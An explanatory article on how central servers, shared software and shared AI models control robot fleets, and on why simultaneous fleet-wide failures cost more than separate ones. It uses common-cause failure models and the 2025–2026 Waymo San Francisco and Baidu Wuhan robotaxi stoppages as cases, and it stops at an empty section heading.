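# Central control of robot fleets and the risk of fleet-wide failure

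## How one server or model commands many robots

A robot fleet is a group of robots under common management, such as carts that carry shelves around a warehouse, wheeled cabinets that deliver medicines to hospital wards, vacuum cleaners in many thousands of homes, or driverless taxis in a city. Most of these robots get tasks from a server, software from their maker and, increasingly, decisions from an AI model that many robots run in identical copies. Operators centralise control because it makes fleets cheaper to run. A server that tracks every robot on a floor can send the nearest one to a task and keep two robots from entering the same aisle, and a maker that updates its robots over a network does not have to send a technician to each one.

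The drawback of central control is that one fault or intruder can affect many robots at once. Most documented cases were either stoppages or weaknesses that someone reported before they did harm, and few injured anyone. The consequences depend largely on where in the chain of command the fault lies, and on what the machines below it can still do, and which commands they can reject, without the failed part.

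Amazon has the largest fleet. In 2025 it announced its one millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities. *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) still gave the total as "over 1 million" in October 2026. A month later, *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) gave it as "maybe even 1.5 million", a journalist's loose estimate.

### One order on its way to the motors

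When a customer buys a kettle, the warehouse's order system looks up which shelf holds one and which packing station should receive it. It then creates a transport job but does not choose the robot. This layer works at the pace of incoming orders. If it fails, the layer below finishes its existing jobs and then runs out of work.

The fleet manager is software that assigns tasks and routes to many robots from a server in the building or in the cloud. It picks a robot for each task, computes a route, determines which robot goes first at a crossing, breaks deadlocks and sends robots with low batteries to charge. It has to recalculate constantly because each robot's movement changes the best plan for the others. Amazon's fleet already uses all its available computing time to improve its plans, according to the company's explanation in Logistics Matters' *Amazon using large language models to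 manage robot fleets*.

The fleet manager then commonly sends the route to the robot using VDA 5050, an interface that the German car industry's association (VDA) and its machinery counterpart (VDMA) publish together. The current version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), specifies that all messages pass through a message broker, a server that relays status reports and commands between robots, apps and the fleet manager. Each robot receives orders on its own channel and reports its state on another.

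An order is a list of points on the floor and the stretches between them, and the fleet manager marks each as released or not yet released. The robot may drive the released part, called the base. The rest, called the horizon, can still change. In the specification's example, a robot receives the route f, d, g, b, h with only the first three points released. It drives to g and stops there unless an update arrives. Normally an update arrives before the robot has to stop, releasing b and h and adding a point i to the horizon, so the robot continues without braking.

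Wireless messages can get lost, so the fleet manager cannot revise a base once it has sent it. It can send a cancellation, but VDA treats that as unreliable too. A robot that loses its connection to the broker keeps its order and drives to the last released point. The length of the base therefore determines how far a robot will travel on an instruction that the server can no longer take back. A shorter base reduces driving on old information but causes more braking. The robot reports its state to the fleet manager whenever something relevant changes and at least every 30 seconds, and a heartbeat signal between robot and broker is used to detect a lost connection.

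The next link in the chain is the on-robot controller, the computer in each robot that turns a task or route into motion. Many times a second, it works out where the robot is, follows the route and triggers actions such as lifting the shelf. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for humanoid robots, where the layers are easiest to see. In the GR00T N1 model, the part that interprets images and instructions runs 10 times a second and the part that produces movements runs 120 times. A rival system, Helix, issues movement commands 200 times a second, and the joint controller beneath it runs at kilohertz rates. A robot can wait for a nearby server's reply when planning or learning, but not when balancing. If the connection drops, a wheeled cart may just stand still, but a walking robot has to keep balancing.

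Under VDA 5050, the controller rejects orders that contain a formatting error, refer to a map it does not hold, start too far from the robot, or require a lift higher than the robot's mast can reach. These checks test whether the robot can carry out an order, but it has very little information for determining whether it should. The fleet manager holds the full route network and its restrictions, such as which robot may use which aisle, and VDA specifies that those restrictions do not go to the robot. An optional feature lets a robot store blocked zones and speed limits, but the fleet manager supplies those as well.

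Safety functions run alongside the controller and are built to a stated reliability to prevent injury. For example, a laser scanner stops the drive when a person is near. These functions work without approval from the server. At the lowest level, the motor drives regulate current and speed without any information about the task, and they are usually designed to brake if they lose contact with the controller above them. A scanner that detects people in the aisle cannot detect that a robot is heading to the wrong destination. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned components, notes that "a stable controller may faithfully execute an unsafe objective". The survey also warns that stopping is not always safe, since a robot that is balancing or bearing a load can cause harm by halting.

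### What the common interface leaves open

The VDA 5050 standard, which first appeared in 2019, is meant to let one control system run robots from different makers. Before that, buyers usually got the fleet manager and the robots as a package. The two are no longer "an inseparable unit", according to *What is the VDA 5050?* by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which leads the technical work on the standard. Version 3.0, released in March 2026, is the first to properly account for robots that plan their own paths between points. Most robots on factory floors still use version 2.x, according to the software vendor FlowFuse (2026).

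A buyer can infer little about safety from compliance with VDA 5050. The specification is voluntary and expressly excludes safety requirements, traffic management logic and cybersecurity. Who may send orders to which robot depends on how the operator sets up the broker. The messaging protocol sends orders on a best-effort basis without confirming delivery, so the fleet manager uses the robot's next state report to confirm that an order arrived. Two warehouses can both follow the specification fully and still differ widely in how well they resist an intruder or in what happens when a person steps into an aisle.

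### The same chain in hospitals and homes

In a hospital, a nurse or pharmacist requests a delivery at a screen. The fleet manager chooses a robot and plans a trip that may cross several floors, and the on-robot controller drives it along corridors among patients, visitors and beds. As in the warehouse, scanners and bumpers on the robot guard against collisions. Unlike the warehouse robot, the hospital robot also depends on the building's lifts and doors. It is a wheeled cabinet that cannot press a lift button, so the fleet manager typically calls the lift and opens the doors for it. If the fleet manager becomes unavailable, the robot may still finish its stretch of corridor, but it then gets stuck waiting at the lift, possibly in the way of a bed.

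Central servers control much less of a robot's motion in the home. A tap in a phone app typically travels to the maker's cloud service, through a message broker there, and back down to a robot vacuum in the next room. Vacuums in different homes don't need to be coordinated, so there is hardly a fleet manager. The robot plans its own path, and its bumper and stair sensors work locally. When the cloud fails, a typical model still starts from the button on its lid, though the app and voice control stop working. But the cloud can hold a connection to every unit the maker has sold, in every country, which no warehouse server does. Nguyen and colleagues expect something similar for humanoids, with hundreds at a single factory and a much larger population in homes and workplaces under one service provider.

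### Channels that run beside the chain

Over-the-air updates bypass the order system and the fleet manager. They deliver new software, settings or model weights over a network, and they change how a robot responds to every later order. An update can reach a whole fleet in one night unless the maker uses a staged rollout, which starts with a few robots.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and certificates that robots and servers use to verify each other's identity. They determine whose commands a robot accepts. If a maker puts the same key into every robot, a leak from one of them exposes all the others, even those at sites with separate servers.

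In remote assistance, human staff answer robots' questions or guide them from a distance. One small team can look after a large fleet because robots seldom need help at the same moment. Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, has tried to reduce the need for help further by supplying paying customers with a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The company aimed it at the situations in which robots most often got stuck and called for a person, and Fortune (2026) reported that it roughly halved the rate of those calls. Unlike remote staff, who help robots one at a time, a new model affects every robot that receives it.

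### Four meanings of "centralised"

People call a fleet centralised when it has one dispatcher, one cloud service, one software version or one learned model, but a fleet can have any one of these without the others.

A single fleet manager, or dispatcher, assigns work to the robots. It can run on a server in the building, without an internet connection, and direct robots from five makers that share no code. The VDA 5050 interface standard makes it easier to direct robots from different makers, so it tends to bring more robots under one dispatcher while reducing dependence on any one maker's software.

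One cloud service is the case of the home vacuum cleaners. Nothing coordinates them, but they all log in to the same remote servers.

Robots that run the same software version can fail together even if no network connects them. If a technician loaded the same program onto every robot from a memory stick, an error in how that program handles dates would affect all of them on the same day.

Robots that share a learned model all run the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Two warehouses with different owners and fleet managers could both buy robots with the same weights, and those robots would tend to misread the same scene in the same way. Robots with the same software version can also have different models, because the same program can run different weights.

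### DeepFleet, a model trained on whole fleets

Amazon's DeepFleet brings a learned model into dispatching. Amazon presented it in 2025 as an AI model that would coordinate robots across its warehouses, like a city's traffic management system, and cut their travel time by 10%. The technical paper from Amazon Robotics, *DEEPFLEET* (2025), addresses the narrower task of predicting how a fleet will move.

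The researchers treat a warehouse floor as a network of points, on which robots carry out tasks from "a centralized coordinator". At each moment a robot has a position, a heading, a goal and a load status. It can move forward some number of points, turn, load, unload or wait. The researchers train the model on millions of robot-hours of movement records from Amazon's warehouses, and it learns to continue the record much as a language model learns to continue a text.

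The team built four architectures, which differ mainly in how much of the floor each prediction takes into account. They tested them on seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of training, running each model 60 seconds ahead and comparing the result with what the robots did. Position error is the average distance between the predicted and true paths after the best possible alignment in time. Congestion error is the relative difference between the predicted and actual share of a robot's travel time lost to other robots. That share is (*t* − *t*₀)/*t*, where *t* is the robot's travel time and *t*₀ is the time it would need if robots could pass through one another.

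| Architecture | What the model takes in | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | The 30 nearest robots and nearby objects and floor markers | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.68 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's recent history plus a snapshot of the whole floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.11 m | 9.6% |
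| Image-floor | 60 seconds of the whole floor, as a series of images | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.02 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 4 seconds of the whole floor, as a network of points | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.75 m | 14.2% |

The robot-centric model did best on most measures, though the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots would load and unload. The image-floor model clearly failed, predicting that robots would jump across the floor from one second to the next. The comparison is rough because the team sized each model to fit the available hardware and trained the models on different amounts of data. Still, the smallest model, with about a seventieth of the largest model's parameters, came second at predicting position. This suggests that local interactions between robots carry most of the information.

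The most detailed action in the model is "move forward by so many points", which the on-robot controller would still have to turn into wheel speeds. The model did not direct a fleet in the experiments. *DEEPFLEET* describes congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as applications still in development. The paper reports no trial of travel time, so the company's announcement is the only source for the 10% figure.

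DeepFleet's robot-centric version applies the same weights to each robot in turn, but it computes the whole floor in one batch. This makes it different from a model copied onto every robot, and it probably runs beside the fleet manager. If Amazon ran one set of weights at all its sites, warehouses that now have separate dispatchers would then share a weakness.

### Words for the ways a fleet can fail

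A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops or corrupts the whole system, such as a message broker or a fleet manager without a backup. A common-cause failure is the failure of several units from one shared cause, such as a server, an update, a credential or a model. When a server crash halts every robot on a floor, the server is a single point of failure and the robots' stoppage is a common-cause failure. When 500 robots fail because they carry the same software error, the failure has a common cause but no single point of failure, because each robot fails by itself and repairing any one machine would not restore the rest.

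A backup server protects a warehouse against a broken disk in the first server, but not against a bug in a program that both servers run. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power among the things that supposedly redundant parts may share.

The blast radius is the number or share of robots that one fault or intrusion can affect. Amazon has, in round figures, a million robots in 300 facilities, or about 3,300 per site, so losing every fleet manager in one average building would idle roughly 0.3% of the fleet. A faulty update for one type of robot could reach that type in every building that uses it, though it would miss the other types Amazon runs.

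## Why simultaneous failures are worse than separate ones

The blast radius of a fault is the number of robots it affects, not how often it occurs or how long the robots stay out of action. Two fleets can have the same average number of breakdowns even if robots in one fleet only ever fail one at a time, while in the other the whole fleet stops at once, once in a decade.

### The beta-factor model

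Nuclear engineers met this problem early, because reactors have spare pumps, valves and generators so that one breakdown does not disable a safety system. A spare pump helps much less if whatever breaks the first pump tends to break the second. In 1974, K. N. Fleming of the reactor company General Atomic proposed a simple way to quantify this problem, called the beta-factor model. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes it as the first model that analysts applied to common-cause failures in practical risk studies.

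The model splits each unit's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect only one unit. The second covers failures from a cause that all the units share, and the model assumes that whenever this cause occurs, every unit fails. Beta is the fraction of a unit's failures that are common-cause failures, so it is also the probability that when one robot fails, all the others fail with it.

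Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguishes the root cause, which explains why a unit failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several units failed. Coupling factors are similarities between units, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location. Robots of one model in one warehouse share nearly all of these.

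Engineers often get beta from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions about topics such as physical separation and staff training. According to Rausand, it gives a beta between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit that makes the decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry them out.

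Field data can give higher betas. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with operating staff. They suggested betas from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, while a 2013 handbook gave 5% to 7% for the same kinds of equipment. All these figures come from industrial plant, so a beta of 1% for a robot fleet is an assumption, and a fairly optimistic one.

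### A fleet of 1,000 robots

Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has a 0.001 chance of stopping in any hour, so that each stops about once every six weeks. The fleet then averages one stop an hour. If the stops are independent, no more than two robots stop in most hours. The chance of ten or more stops in the same hour is about 1 in 9 million, so in a fleet that works around the clock this would happen roughly once in a thousand years.

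If beta is now 1%, each robot has a 0.00099 chance of stopping alone in any hour and a 0.00001 chance of stopping with all the others. The average number of stops is still 1,000 × 0.00099 + 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. But all 1,000 robots now stop together about once in 100,000 hours, or 11 years. An hour with ten or more stops is about 90 times as likely as before, and in nearly every such hour the entire fleet is down.

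A warehouse manager may find it tolerable for a fleet to stop completely once in 11 years. But a supplier with 100 such fleets that fail independently would see one stop completely about every six weeks.

### The limit on rescue

If rescuing a stopped robot takes one person ten minutes, a site with five people for the job can rescue 30 robots an hour. Normally only one robot an hour stops, so they spend about 3% of their time on rescues, and a manager could reasonably decide that five people are too many. If all 1,000 robots stop at once, the same five people need about 33 hours of continuous work (1,000 ÷ 30) to rescue them. If they work one eight-hour shift a day, they finish on the fifth day.

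Robots that stop together lose more time than robots that stop separately, because they have to wait for rescuers. An ordinary stop puts one robot out of action for ten minutes if someone gets there at once. In the fleet-wide stop, a robot is out of action for nearly 17 hours on average, even with rescuers working around the clock. Over 100,000 hours, the fleet loses 16,500 robot-hours to 99,000 separate stops and about 16,700 to the single shared stop. Shared failures therefore account for 1% of the stops and half of the lost time. If twice as many robots stop together, each waits twice as long on average, so the total loss grows with the square of the number of robots.

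This applies when each robot needs individual attention, even remotely, but not when the robots resume by themselves once a server comes back. *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 led Waymo's driverless taxis to send more simultaneous requests than its remote assistance could handle, and dozens stopped in the street.

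### What an average leaves out

A common measure of safety for driverless cars is injuries per million miles. Because it divides total injuries by distance, a hundred injuries on a hundred different days give the same rate as a hundred in one minute. Beta therefore does not affect the rate, just as it did not affect the average number of stops. The measure also leaves out any stoppage that injures nobody, even if it blocks a road that an ambulance needs.

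It also takes a very long record to show that fleet-wide stops are rare. A fleet with a beta of 1% has a 92% chance of getting through its first year without a fleet-wide stop. In a year without one, it would be expected to average 0.99 stops an hour instead of 1, so it would look slightly more reliable than it is. Adding robots hardly helps, because a thousand robots produce a thousand robot-hours of evidence about separate failures every hour but only one fleet-hour of evidence about shared ones. To be 95% confident that fleet-wide stops come less than once in 100,000 hours, an operator would need about 300,000 hours (34 years) without one, and nobody will run the same software for that long.

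More than 100 of Baidu's 1,000-plus robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in traffic. Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, told the BBC afterwards that driverless cars may be safer on average than human drivers but could "still go wrong in completely new ways" (quoted in The Next Web).

### Where the model misleads

A shared cause often stops only some of the units. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for US nuclear plants that add up to 405 common-cause events between 1997 and 2020. Only 69 of them were complete, meaning that every component in the group failed. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause stops every unit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers it reasonably accurate for groups of up to three or four units and too pessimistic for larger ones. A fleet of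 1,000 robots is far larger than the groups for which the model is considered accurate.

The binomial failure rate model instead allows for shocks that each unit has some chance of surviving. Suppose each shock has a 10% chance of stopping any given robot, and shared causes still account for 1% of each robot's stops. Shocks must then come ten times as often, and each one stops about 100 robots.

| | All stops independent | 1% of stops shared, whole fleet hit | 1% of stops shared, a tenth of the fleet hit |
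|---|---|---|---|
| Average stops per hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time between shared stops | none occur | 11 years | 14 months |
| Robots in each shared stop | none | 1,000 | about 100 |
| Time for five staff to clear it | not applicable | 33 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Robot-hours lost in 100,000 hours | 16,700 | 33,200 | 18,200 |

The last two columns have the same beta, but shared stops waste about ten times as much robot time in one as in the other. An operator therefore needs to know both how common and how large the shared failures are. The same arithmetic is the reason for dividing a fleet on purpose.

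Failures with a shared cause don't always happen at the same time. Rausand describes gas detectors in a damp room that all fail from the humidity, but possibly a long time apart. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, note that shared hardware failures are often spread out, whereas identical software in identical systems can fail at the same moment. A bad batch of wheel bearings would raise a fleet's beta, but five rescuers would probably cope with it. The example instead involves a software error that hits the robots together at midnight. Betas from oil platforms mix slow and sudden failures, so they transfer poorly to robots and could be too high or too low.

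There are also few events to learn from. The nuclear counts fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which is good for the plants but, as Ma and colleagues point out, makes the estimates harder. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, judged about a quarter of the cause-specific estimates they examined too uncertain to use. They also show that a single average can hide large differences between causes. In a pair of components, about 2% of all failure events disable both, but the figure is 22% for failures under extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a cooling-water intake. Hauge and colleagues saw similar unevenness between sites. Some equipment had no common-cause events on some installations and an excessive share on others.

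The most important correction for a robot fleet is probably one that Ma and colleagues make about digital control systems. They argue that if one controller can disable many components, the risk model should treat its failure as a separate event rather than include it in beta. By the same reasoning, an operator should estimate directly how often the fleet manager fails and what the robots do then, and reserve beta for shared causes that nobody thought to list.

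Rausand adds a warning for anyone who uses the model to track improvements. The model holds the total failure rate, λ, constant, so lowering beta raises the rate of separate failures. An engineer who removes a shared software error therefore has to lower λ as well as beta, or the robots will look more likely to fail alone.

### What central control gives in return

The connections that spread a fault through a fleet are also used to send the repair, as when Waymo sent its cars a software fix after the San Francisco power cut.

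Robots under central control can also learn from one another. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), researchers ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. They used the robots' attempts and corrections from human helpers to train one shared policy, the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into movement, then sent the improved policy back to the robots. It reached an average success rate of 95%, with the largest gains on long tasks, some of which took three to five minutes. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which four robot arms together learned to open an unfamiliar door, which a policy from a single robot could not do. In their survey, they compare ten methods of sharing experience and find that none of the underlying studies examined how an unsafe update might spread.

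Central control can also improve traffic flow. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) compares a planner that ranks all robots by priority and plans some way ahead with PIBT, a decentralised method that settles right of way one step at a time. PIBT needed the least computing time but had clearly lower throughput, because it does not look ahead and suffers more from congestion. However, another planner that covers the whole floor, RH-PBS, performed much worse as the floor filled up, so planning for the whole floor does not guarantee good results.

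Central monitoring also lets an operator send help where it is needed most. Nguyen and colleagues describe Fleet-DAgger, a method that sends human helpers first to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face a high risk, then uses the helpers' demonstrations to improve the policy for every robot. It assumes a supervisor can switch between robots instantly. In practice, as a person supervises more robots, their workload rises and their awareness of each robot's situation falls. In a fleet-wide failure, every robot would qualify for help at once.

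### When a lower average is worth a rare fleet-wide failure

Suppose central control halves the separate stops in the 1,000-robot fleet, from one an hour to one every two hours, but adds one fleet-wide stop every 100,000 hours. Over that period it prevents 50,000 separate stops, which saves about 8,300 robot-hours. If five people have to visit every robot after the fleet-wide stop, the fleet loses 16,700 robot-hours, about twice what central control saved. If restarting the server brings all the robots back within an hour, the fleet loses at most 1,000 robot-hours, far less than it saved. The break-even point is an average outage of a little over eight hours per robot, so whether central control reduces total downtime depends more on recovery time than on beta.

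The same reasoning works for injuries. If central control prevents ten injuries a year, a shared fault that occurs once in 11 years would have to injure about 114 people to cancel the benefit. A fault that only makes robots stand still seems unlikely to do that, so central control's lower average should usually outweigh the risk. The argument is weaker where a shared fault could make heavy machines move. The calculation gives 114 injuries in one night the same weight as 114 spread over 11 years, but a city's ambulances and hospitals can handle only the second. The 11-year figure also depends on a guess at beta. With a beta of 10%, the fault would occur every 14 months, and 11 injuries each time would cancel the benefit.

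### What makes a fleet failure catastrophic

The severity of a fleet failure is better measured by harm and recovery time than by the number of robots that stop. By this measure, a failure is catastrophic if one shared cause kills or seriously injures people, or if it removes a service for longer than the people who depend on it can safely manage without. The number still matters because stopping more robots tends to increase both harm and recovery time.

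By this definition, a thousand vacuum cleaners that go offline for a week are a nuisance. Twenty hospital carts that stop for half a day with medicines locked inside could be a catastrophe if staff have no other way to get those medicines. Three lifting machines that drop their loads on people cause a catastrophe immediately, even if they are working again a minute later. The Wuhan stoppage was large, but police reported no injuries, so it did not meet the test of harm.

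Accounting for recovery can reverse the order of two risks. In an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a reactor has lost its outside power supply. Before analysts allow for the chance of recovery in time, a shared failure of the diesel generators looks about four times as likely to end in core damage as a shared failure of the batteries. Once they allow for it, the generator failure is only about one-eleventh as likely to cause core damage as the battery failure.

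The time available also depends on what the failed part was serving. In a second example, two valves stick and cut off cooling water. The emergency pumps can run without it for a little more than an hour, which is usually long enough for operators to restore the supply, but the diesel generators fail within minutes. Likewise, a hospital ward that stocks a day's medicines can wait longer for the carts than one that relies on hourly deliveries.

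## When the control server or its connection fails

A robot can detect a server crash only indirectly, from the absence of an expected message. Usually, one machine sends another a heartbeat, a short message repeated at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If no heartbeat arrives within a set period, called the timeout, the receiver treats the connection as lost.

In MQTT, the messaging protocol that VDA 5050 uses, a robot connecting to the message broker specifies the longest time it will go without sending anything, say 20 seconds. If it has nothing to report in that time, it sends a small ping and the broker replies. If the broker receives nothing for one and a half times the specified period, here 30 seconds, it closes the connection. It can then send the fleet manager a message that the robot stored with it in advance, reporting the lost connection. The robot also closes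 the connection if its pings go unanswered.

A working heartbeat proves only that the broker is running. If the fleet manager behind the broker crashes, the robot still gets answers to its pings but receives no new orders. It drives to the last released point and waits there, as it would when there is no work. Detecting this failure requires a second timer, on messages from the fleet manager itself. A robot that asks people for help needs another timer for their replies.

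A very short timeout would keep stopping carts unnecessarily, because Wi-Fi often drops out briefly when a cart moves from one access point to the next, but a longer one lets them travel further before they react. With a ten-second timeout, a cart moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres before it reacts, unless it reaches the end of its released route first. A remotely steered machine needs a much shorter timeout, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in every second without a connection. Robots of one type tend to have the same timeout, so when their server fails they all react within the same few seconds.

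### What the robot does next

A robot that has lost contact can carry on, finish its task, pull aside or stop where it is. The best choice depends on what the connection provided. A home vacuum that needed only a start command can clean the rest of the floor. A warehouse cart can finish the stretch of route the fleet manager has released, but beyond that point it has no information about which robot has right of way. A driverless taxi plans its own path, so it can usually keep going until it finds a place to stop at the kerb. A remotely steered machine has lost its driver and has to stop at once.

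Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state, often a stop, that an automated road vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely. Under the definitions of the engineering society SAE, a car can reach this condition by pulling off the road or by halting in its lane. A company can therefore truthfully say, without specifying whether its cars will block the road, that they enter a minimal risk condition when they lose contact.

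In early 2026, seven companies described their arrangements in letters to US senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck whose request for help goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo and Zoox also described pulling over, and Waymo said its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place. Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. Nuro wrote only that its vehicles come to "a safe state". Of the seven, only Tesla lets its staff drive a car directly, as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo spreads its remote staff over four sites so that the others can take over if one fails. These accounts describe how the companies designed their systems but include no test results, and Waymo kept its detailed fallback procedures confidential.

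### Why a hundred stops are worse than one

Stopping is usually a good choice for a single car in trouble. The car no longer poses the danger of a moving vehicle, other drivers can steer around it, and someone comes to fetch it. These advantages shrink as more cars stop. If the cars block every lane, other drivers cannot steer around them, and the people who would fetch them get stuck in the same traffic.

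Suppose a stopped car has a 1% chance of blocking an ambulance before someone moves it. If 100 cars stop in separate places, the chance that at least one blocks an ambulance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true figure would probably be higher, because each car would wait longer to be moved if there were too few rescuers, as in the earlier example of 1,000 stopped robots.

Stopped robots can also block each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others during San Francisco's blackout. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that handles each car's request separately. In a hospital corridor, one stopped cart normally leaves room for a bed to pass, but two side by side may not, and a row of carts waiting at a lift can keep staff from using it.

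### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan has the largest fully driverless operation of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways there, according to a police notice summarised in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A commentary published in July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), put the number at 80 to 100. Either figure is around a tenth of Baidu's Wuhan fleet, and Baidu has not explained why these cars stopped and the others did not.

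Several drivers ran into the back of stopped robotaxis, but police reported no injuries. The longest wait for a passenger was nearly two hours. The doors opened, so passengers were not locked in, but Reuters reported that some hesitated to get out. One of them, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road with heavy traffic passing close by. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported that Lu's 20-minute trip took almost two hours. Customer service did not answer, and after about half an hour an automated voice gave the cause as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded.

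Other passengers had different experiences with the help buttons. One reached an agent in well under a minute, was told of a network fault, opened the door and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed the emergency button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and then needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) on the news portal 凤凰网. These accounts suggest overloaded help lines at least as much as broken buttons. Some passengers called the police, who worked with company staff to empty the cars one by one and tow them away. The last passengers were out by the early hours of 1 April.

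The cause is still uncertain. The police finding of a "system failure" was preliminary, and it would fit a crashed server, a lost connection, a bad update or a fault in the driving software. The day after the event, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers rather than a fault in the driving software. By July, the 凤凰网 commentary was presenting this inference as the established root cause, saying without citing any investigation that the cars had lost their connection to the cloud and stopped where they were to minimise risk.

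It is reasonable to guess that the cars lost contact with the server, because they stopped at about the same time and both an automated voice and a human agent told passengers that the network was at fault. But passengers would have seen the same thing if the server had been reachable and sent wrong replies, and identical software can also fail in many cars at once. Lu's car moved after the SOS system responded, so at least that car could still drive.

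On 2 April a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. In September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor the repairs. No official explanation appears to have followed by the end of November.

China responded to the stoppage of Baidu's cars by suspending new licences for highly automated vehicles and halting expansion and new test projects, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). This also held back Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars were not involved in the stoppage. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that authorisations were in force again by 23 July.

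Baidu had suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April and kept it suspended for four months. At the beginning of August, people could again order rides in three districts: the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang. Users reported completing trips in the Economic Development Zone, but in Caidian they reported long waits with no car. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), from the business site 虎嗅网, reported that around mid-November local officials still described Baidu as testing on roads in the development zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial trials. The August return was therefore partial, and its exact status is unclear.

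### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The San Francisco stoppage, three months earlier, began with a fault outside the fleet, a power cut that darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city on a Saturday afternoon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day without trouble, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it goes. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, when requests were occasional and placed little burden on staff.

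At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later it gave both to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. In that filing, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first signals had failed by noon, but Waymo saw no notable problems for the first few hours. Around 3 pm it began recalling some cars because its depots had lost power. Around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

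Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, nearly two for each vehicle. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. The count overstates the signal problem because it includes stops in ordinary congestion and behind other stationary vehicles. It also doesn't show how long each stop lasted.

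*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. Seven incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency reported no resulting injuries or deaths, but cautioned that its staff had been too busy to record everything.

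Waymo's account and the city's differ on some points. Waymo reported no notable difficulty at signals before about 5 pm, but at about 2:20 pm firefighters found one of its cars blocking the road outside the substation where the power cut had started. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides prevents new trips, but it doesn't clear cars already blocking a junction, and cars returning to a depot may still have to cross dark signals.

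### How a few questions became a queue

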